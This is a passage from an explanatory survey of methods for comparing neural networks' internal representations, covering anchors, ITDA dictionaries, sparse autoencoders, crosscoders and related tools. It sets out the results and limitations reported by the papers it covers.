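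This difference also makes the equal scores less reassuring. The researchers warn that their test may favour simple characteristics such as colour, which are the kind of feature that ITDA found.

The study decomposed only one model, so it supports using ITDA to describe an image generator's activations but provides no evidence that overlapping labels measure how similar two generators are.

Shabalin and colleagues suggest comparing Schnell with Dev, the other released version of FLUX.1, in future work. Dev needs at least 20 steps to make a picture. Researchers could give both versions the same description and starting noise, then match patches at the first step. After that, the two versions would be working on different unfinished pictures, so to compare later steps, researchers would have to give both the same partly noisy picture.

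### Anchors for game-playing agents

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, often fail when their surroundings look different. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) used anchors to reuse parts of such agents in a car-racing game. It treated each agent as an encoder, which turns a picture of the track into an activation, and a controller, which uses the activation to choose an action.

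The anchors were pairs of pictures showing the same moment in a game under two conditions, such as green and red grass. The researchers made them by replaying the same actions with the same random seed in both versions of the game, or by recolouring the pictures directly.

The encoder keeps changing during training, which moves the anchors while the controller is learning from them. Ricciardi and colleagues therefore use a running average of each anchor's old and new activations. (Their printed formula gives the new activation a weight of 0.999, which would hardly slow the change, so the two weights are probably swapped.)

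Stitched agents using relative representations averaged 776 to 810 with green, red and blue grass, compared with −4 to 175 using raw activations. Unstitched agents with relative representations scored 797 to 832, so switching encoders lowered scores only slightly.

Stitching worked less well across larger changes. When the encoder came from an agent trained with a distant camera, stitched agents scored 527 to 605 on the standard task, although that agent had scored 820 with its own controller. Stitched agents with controllers trained to drive slowly scored only 268 to 564. Relative representations were partly responsible, since they had already lowered the unstitched agent's score on the slow-driving task from 996 to 624.

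Training an agent for every combination of four visual conditions and four tasks would take 52 hours. Ricciardi and colleagues calculate that four agents, which take 13 hours to train, supply the parts for all the combinations, though the parts don't work equally well in every one.

The agents also have to train on relative representations from the start, which isn't always possible. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) instead fits a map between trained agents. It reports a strong improvement in a setting where R3L agents could not be trained. But in another game, LunarLander, agents stitched this way did much worse than unstitched ones.

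### Linking images to text

ASIF connects an image network and a text network that have never trained together. Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022), in *ASIF*, used 1.6 million photographs and their captions as parallel anchors. To find the best caption for a new photograph, the method takes four steps:

1. Compute the photograph's cosines to all the stored photographs.
2. Keep the 800 largest, raise them to the eighth power and set the rest to zero.
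3. Do the same for each candidate caption, using the stored captions.
4. Choose the caption whose list is most similar to the photograph's list.

For classification, the candidates are phrases such as "a photo of a triumphal arch", one for each class.

The second step matters because the small similarities to unrelated pictures would otherwise add up and outweigh the few useful ones. Raising the entries to the eighth power increases the contrast further. A cosine of 0.9 is 1.5 times as large as a cosine of 0.6, but after this step it is about 26 times as large. The resulting list resembles a sparse code, except that ASIF picks all its entries at once and doesn't optimize them to rebuild the activation.

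ASIF classified 60.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly. CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together, reached 68.6% with 400 million pairs, but a version trained on 15 million reached only 31.3%. The comparison favours ASIF because its image network had already trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. With a smaller image network trained without labels, ASIF scored 53.0%. On CIFAR-100, the better version of ASIF scored 50.2% and CLIP scored 68.7%.

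The pairs also determine what ASIF can recognise, and researchers can change them without retraining. On satellite pictures, ASIF initially scored 29.4%, compared with 54.1% for CLIP. Adding 100 pairs from the satellite collection raised its score to 82.2%.

Each prediction can also be traced to particular image-caption pairs. Norelli and colleagues examined how ASIF classified a picture of a triumphal arch and found that one of the most similar stored pictures had a caption about AC Milan's players celebrating on a bus. They could remove that pair by deleting its two activations.

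### Communication between devices

A device usually can't use activations sent by another device whose network was trained separately. Hüttebräucker and colleagues have the sender transmit similarities to shared anchors instead, which the receiver converts into its own coordinates. They tested this set-up with pretrained image networks in the comparison of averaged and random anchors described earlier.

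The number of anchors also sets the length of the message. *Dynamic Relative Representations for Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2024) uses this to adjust how much the sender compresses the data, in order to save energy. For example, sending 96 cosines instead of an activation with 768 coordinates cuts the number of values to an eighth, but with so few anchors the receiver can recover only part of the activation.

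### Greedily built dictionaries across networks

These applications compare or connect networks through anchors. A limited search found no test that uses greedily selected dictionaries to compare networks outside language, though one may exist. The search found only the ITDA paper by Leask and colleagues, whose comparisons involve language models.

Small image classifiers would suit an anchor set well, because researchers can train many copies from different random starts with little compute and repeat the layer-matching test. Whole pictures would be the simplest labels. Patches would give a larger pool, but many patches in a picture of a clear sky have nearly the same activation, which could cause the same missed matches as interchangeable contexts in text.

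With graphs, the pool can instead be too small. Cora has only about 2,700 nodes, so two dictionaries of 1,000 randomly chosen nodes each would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.23.

Shabalin and colleagues' normalisation of FLUX.1 might not suit such a comparison either, because rotating a network can change the labels under that normalisation. Full whitening avoids this, because if two networks' activations differ by an invertible affine map, their whitened activations differ only by a rotation. But whitening also amplifies noise, so researchers would need to test whether the labels remain stable between runs.

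## Stored activations or learned features

A dictionary of stored activations is quick to build, and its atoms come with labels. An SAE takes much longer to train, but the best SAEs rebuild activations more accurately. Researchers can also train a single SAE on several networks. Stored activations suit large numbers of quick comparisons. Learned features are more useful for identifying what differs between two networks, though they can also indicate differences that don't exist.

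### ITDA and SAEs on the same model

Leask and colleagues compared ITDA with SAEs on the residual streams of three language models: Pythia with 70 million parameters, Pythia with 160 million, and Google's Gemma 2 with two billion. Their main measure was the cross-entropy loss score. Cross-entropy loss is higher the less probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. The researchers replaced a layer's activations with their reconstructions, ran the rest of the model and computed

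score = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

Here H* is the loss with the reconstructions, H_orig is the model's normal loss, and H₀ is the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstructions work as well as the originals, and 0 means they work no better than zeros.

Zeroing a layer makes the predictions much worse, so even a poor reconstruction can score well. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and the loss with zeros is 12. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 3.9 scores (3.9 − 12) / (3 − 12) = 0.9, but the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token falls to 41% of its normal value.

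The comparison included two main kinds of SAE. A ReLU SAE, the original kind, sets negative entries of the code to zero and penalises the total size of the rest. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, so it needs no such penalty. On the Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs.

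ITDA reached its best performance with 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs trained on hundreds of millions. More text would therefore probably not close the performance gap, but a larger dictionary might. Leask and colleagues cropped the ITDA dictionaries to the size of the SAEs, and they point out that ITDA needs little enough compute to build much larger ones. They also warn that the size of a dictionary affects how interpretable it is. A larger dictionary slows down matching pursuit as well.

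The saving in training compute matters most for large models. The largest published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost five billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself. Leask and colleagues built ITDA dictionaries for the 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer graphics card, when the largest model with open SAEs that they knew of had 27 billion parameters. But they considered benchmarks too compute-intensive at that scale, so they report no reconstruction scores for Llama. ITDA did worst on the largest of the three models they benchmarked, so we shouldn't assume that it reconstructs Llama's activations well.

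### What the labels reveal about Llama

For layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter model, Leask and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 17,939 atoms contributed to the activations from 10,000 prompts. They describe three atoms in detail.

| Atom | Labelled token | Inputs with large coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "How", at the start of an article | "How", mostly at the start of a question |
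| 16990 | "surprising" | Expressions of surprise, such as "It astounds me" |
| 17002 | "a", in an advertisement for homework help | Offers of help, especially with studying |

The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that interpretable atoms exist, but not how common they are.

The label of atom 17002, the token "a", is misleading because the atom mostly responds to offers of help. The evidence for this interpretation is thin, however. Leask and colleagues list five inputs with coefficients above 2. Two repeat the advertisement's wording, so they probably come from the same text. Two others offer help with studying and with running a business. The fifth is a software notice with the list marker "a)", which fits the literal label better.

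The atom may well respond to both the word "a" and offers of help, because a stored activation holds everything the network represents at that token. Suppose the first coordinate stands for the word, the second stands for the topic, and the atom is (0.6, 0.8). Its inner product with an activation that contains only the word, (1, 0), is 0.6, and with one that contains only the topic, (0, 1), it is 0.8. Matching pursuit could pick the atom for either, and the label doesn't show which. Researchers therefore have to read the whole passage and look at the inputs that use the atom, as they would for an SAE feature.

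### Interpretability scores

Automated interpretability tests try to replace this reading with a score. As in the FLUX.1 test, a language model describes what the inputs that activate a feature have in common. Here the model also uses its description to predict which new inputs will activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. On reconstruction and interpretability tests, Leask and colleagues found ITDA often comparable to ReLU SAEs but worse than newer SAEs. They advise strong caution about the interpretability results.

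A high average score for interpretability or reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly to SAEs for the trained models on both measures. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including an untrained network as a baseline.

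Another test, sparse probing, measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept using only the few features that differ most between texts with and without that concept. ITDA's results on this test are not directly comparable with those for SAEs because ITDA's coefficients can be negative, which changes what it means to pick the largest ones.

### Matching two SAEs after training

Researchers can compare networks through learned features by training an SAE on each network and then pairing the features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) pair features whose activations correlate across the two models. They then use SVCCA to compare the SAEs' weight matrices, with paired features in matching rows.

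Unmatched features are weak evidence that the networks differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same network and data, changing only the random seed. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did. When comparing SAEs from two networks, it therefore helps to also match two SAEs from the same network, to see how many features go unmatched because of the seed alone.

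### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for several networks together. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version for a base model and the chat model that developers made from it by fine-tuning. The encoder takes both models' activations for an input and computes one code f. Each model then has its own decoder:

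ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base and ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + b_chat.

Feature j thus has a single strength, fⱼ, but a separate direction in each model. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖).

The last term is known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight.

If only the chat model uses a feature, its direction in the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this by

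Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)),

which is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one with directions of equal length, and 1 for one found only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if the value is at least 0.9.

### Features that only seem to belong to one model

The L1 penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only in two ways. The first, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes 2 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and λ is 1. If d is the length of the feature's direction in each model, training minimises (0.4 − d)² + d for the base model and (2 − d)² + d for the chat model. Since d cannot be negative, the best values are 0 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model. The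 feature then appears purely chat-only, with Δ = 1, even though the base model has it at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature in two. A shared feature with strength f and directions of length 1 in both models adds f(1 + 1) = 2f to the L1 penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same strength and directions together add f + f = 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature.

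Minder and colleagues detect both problems with latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits a model's activations over many inputs:

β = argmin Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ,chat − h(xᵢ)‖².

They compute β for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.4 / 1.5 for the base model and 2 / 1.5 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.2, which reveals the weak base feature that the crosscoder missed.

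To see which problem occurred, they repeat the fit separately on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. The missing feature shows up in the error after complete shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, where other features already account for it.

They tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty found 3,176 chat-only features, but most had one or both problems. The researchers then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty by keeping only the largest entries across a batch of inputs. A split feature takes up two of these limited places instead of one, leaving fewer for other features. This crosscoder marked fewer features as chat-only, but more of them were genuinely specific to the chat model. These included features for false information, personal questions and several reasons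 for refusing a request.

### Comparing models of different architecture

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures and widths. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use them this way, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, taken at points where both models had read the same text.

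A feature that both models use reduces two reconstruction errors at once, so ordinary crosscoders favour shared features. Even among the 500 features of an ordinary crosscoder that were most specific to Llama, Llama's direction made up only 89% of the combined length of the two models' directions on average. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder therefore divides the features into three sets, one for each model and one shared, and prevents each model's own features from contributing to the other's reconstruction. It explained the same fraction of variance as an ordinary crosscoder (0.817).

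On artificial data with 102 known exclusive concepts, it found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also produced more false positives. The exclusive concepts in real models aren't known, so the researchers developed an indirect test. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry a feature across, and added the feature to the activations of both models. A language model then judged how similarly the two behaved. The researchers treated a feature as exclusive if the map couldn't transfer its effect. The dedicated features did better on this test too.

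The Llama–Qwen comparison found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Unmodified Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Qwen feature produced propaganda-like text, and reversing it produced a more truthful answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a feature they hadn't known about, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Reversing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text.

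These are selected successes. Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. The results also varied across five training runs with different seeds or set sizes. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four, while narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two or three.

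The other model may still have the concept that an exclusive feature represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that no direction in the other model corresponds linearly to the feature. Llama can encode information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that steers its output toward them.

### Features that one model can find alone

A crosscoder needs activations from all its models to compute a code. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for image networks. In each training batch, a randomly chosen network's encoder computes the code, and every network's decoder is trained to reconstruct that network's activations from it. After training, any one network's encoder can compute the code without activations from the others.

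*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the method scales the models' codes to equal length, so that a model with large activations doesn't dominate, and then selects the active features from all the codes together. In the other half, it uses one randomly chosen model's code to select the features for all four. Each model keeps its own coefficients, and training also requires its code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

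The paper compares SharedSAE with separate SAEs and with other shared dictionaries trained on the same data. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Method | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE, one model choosing | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.330 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.515 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | 0.869 |

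"Loss recovered" resembles the cross-entropy loss score above, but its baseline replaces activations with their average rather than with zeros, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities for the next token move when reconstructions replace the activations. By this measure, SharedSAE changes the predictions about 20% more than separate SAEs do, a larger gap than in the first two columns.

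The crosscoder's average is low mainly because it explained only 23% of the variance for Gemma-3, compared with 68 to 69% for the other three models. A crosscoder can therefore fail on one model in a mixed group, though this is less likely to matter for a well-matched pair.

SharedSAE's feature activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Some of this agreement follows from the training objective, which rewards codes that work in every model. The high correlation therefore shows that these four models can share a set of features, but not that each would have developed the same features on its own.

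SharedSAE also makes it easier to add models. Ognev and colleagues keep the features and their descriptions fixed and train only a new encoder and decoder for each new model. They report that this reconstructs activations nearly as well as an SAE trained for the new model alone.

### Dictionaries that split by modality

CLIP places matching images and captions close together in a shared space, but SAEs trained on both often learn some features that respond only to images and others that respond only to text. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls a dictionary modality-split if the codes of an image and a text never have an active feature in common. With such a dictionary, the codes of a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" have a cosine similarity of 0, however similar their activations are.

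Kaushik and colleagues prove that sparsity doesn't force this split. Suppose a split dictionary with p features rebuilds n image–text pairs exactly, using at most K features per activation. If the two activations in each pair are positively aligned, there is another dictionary with p + n features that needs at most K + 1 per activation and gives every pair overlapping codes. But this allows one extra feature per pair, so the proof doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size can avoid the split.

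One way to encourage an image and its caption to share features is to train on such pairs and add the penalty Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²), where z and w are the codes of the image and caption. If each code has one active feature with strength 1, the penalty is 2 when the features differ and about 1.41 when they are the same. Training also hides the same random subset of features from both codes, which encourages them to use the same features.

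The researchers tested the codes by classifying images, comparing each image's code with the codes of the class names. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 66% with a standard TopK SAE to 84%, compared with 92% for CLIP's own activations. On ImageNet, it rose only from 30% to 37%, compared with 69% for CLIP's activations. Like parallel anchors, this method needs paired examples.

### Learned atoms with matching pursuit

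Costa and colleagues built an SAE that uses matching pursuit but learns its atoms, which helps separate the effect of ITDA's pursuit from the effect of its stored atoms. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), they tested it on four pretrained vision and vision–language networks, and it explained more variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active features. This suggests that ITDA's weaker reconstruction comes from its stored atoms, not from the pursuit. The evidence is indirect because the main tests used image networks, while Leask and colleagues used language models.

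Adding features never increases matching pursuit's reconstruction error, so the researchers could also use more features per activation after training. TopK SAEs' reconstructions could get worse when the number of active features differed from the number in training.

On CLIP, the method produced more features that responded to both images and text than standard SAEs did, even without a penalty on pairs. The researchers suggest that after the pursuit subtracts what is specific to images or text, the remainder is mostly shared between them. They present the method as a tool for studying features arranged in hierarchies, such as "animal" and "dog", not as a generally better SAE.

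### Testing whether another network contains a concept

Matching two dictionaries can report a false difference when both networks represent a concept but only one dictionary has a feature for it. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, avoid this by looking for one network's concepts in the other's activations. To compare two image classifiers, they:

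1. Collect patches from images that the first network assigns to one class, such as a bird species.
2. Factor the patches' activations into ten concepts, with a strength for each concept in each patch.
3. Fit a sparse linear map that predicts these strengths from the second network's activations for the same patches.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones.

A low correlation suggests that the second network represents the concept poorly. To see how much of the error comes from the fitting, the researchers also predict the strengths from the first network's own activations and compare the two correlations. They might find, for example, that both networks represent a sky background but only one clearly represents a blue jay's tail.

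To check whether the difference matters, they then replace the real strengths of one concept with the predicted ones, rebuild the first network's activations and see whether its classifications change. They conclude that some differences between the models come from concepts that one represents and the other represents poorly. The method can miss a concept that the second network represents nonlinearly.

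### What fine-tuning changed

Leask and colleagues left the comparison of fine-tuned models to future work, so most of the evidence comes from learned dictionaries. If the coordinates of a base model and its fine-tuned version are still aligned, researchers can train an SAE on the difference between their activations. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) call this a diff-SAE in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*.

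To test how much of the change in behaviour each method captured, they added the method's reconstructed change to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap between the predictions from unchanged base activations and those of the chat model, and a BatchTopK crosscoder closed 60%.

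When the researchers instead added the part of the change that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, it also closed 60% of the gap, so the crosscoder had missed as much behaviourally relevant information as it captured. The part that the diff-SAE failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. The percentages for the reconstructed and unreconstructed parts needn't add up to 100 because the later layers are nonlinear.

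The diff-SAE also did better when the researchers used only the features that latent scaling identified as specific to the chat model. It closed more than 40 to 60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, compared with 10 to 20% for the crosscoder and for an SAE trained on the chat model alone. The diff-SAE had many more of these features, but a small version with 2,304 features in total still closed 37 to 55%.

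These results come from a single pair of models, and nobody knows every change that a method should have found. Dumas and colleagues plan to test the methods on models with known modifications. Subtraction also doesn't work for separately trained networks, because their coordinates don't correspond.

ITDA could use matching coordinates in the same way. A researcher could run it on the differences between the two models' activations. Each atom's label would then identify a prompt and token where fine-tuning had a new kind of effect. This idea is untested. Comparing the labels of two ordinary ITDA dictionaries would be simpler, but it could miss changes in the activations that leave the labels the same.

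### Choosing a method

Leask and colleagues see ITDA as most useful for very large models and for studies that need many dictionaries, such as one for each layer at each training checkpoint. They don't recommend replacing SAEs with ITDA where good SAEs already exist. For a closer comparison of two models, the choice depends on whether their coordinates match and on what the researcher counts as a difference.

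| Method | Cost | Data | What the models share | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITDA | Minutes per layer for GPT-2 small, but slow encoding | About a million activations per model | Inputs and labels | One dictionary stored an input's activation and the other didn't, which can also depend on order and threshold |
| Separate SAEs, matched later | Hours per layer for GPT-2 small, plus matching | Often hundreds of millions of tokens per model | Only the text used for matching | A feature has no close partner, perhaps only because of the random seed |
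| Crosscoder | One joint training run | 100 million activation pairs in Jiralerspong and Bricken's tests | One code, with separate directions | One model's direction is close to zero, which latent scaling should confirm |
| Universal SAE or SharedSAE | One joint training run; SharedSAE can add models later | The same inputs for all models | One set of features that each model can use alone | One model rarely uses a feature |
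| Diff-SAE | One training run per fine-tuned model | The same text for both models | Coordinates inherited from the base model | Fine-tuning changed the activation in this direction |
| Learned visual concepts | A small factorisation and regression per class | Image patches from each class | The patches | A linear map can't predict the concept from the other network |
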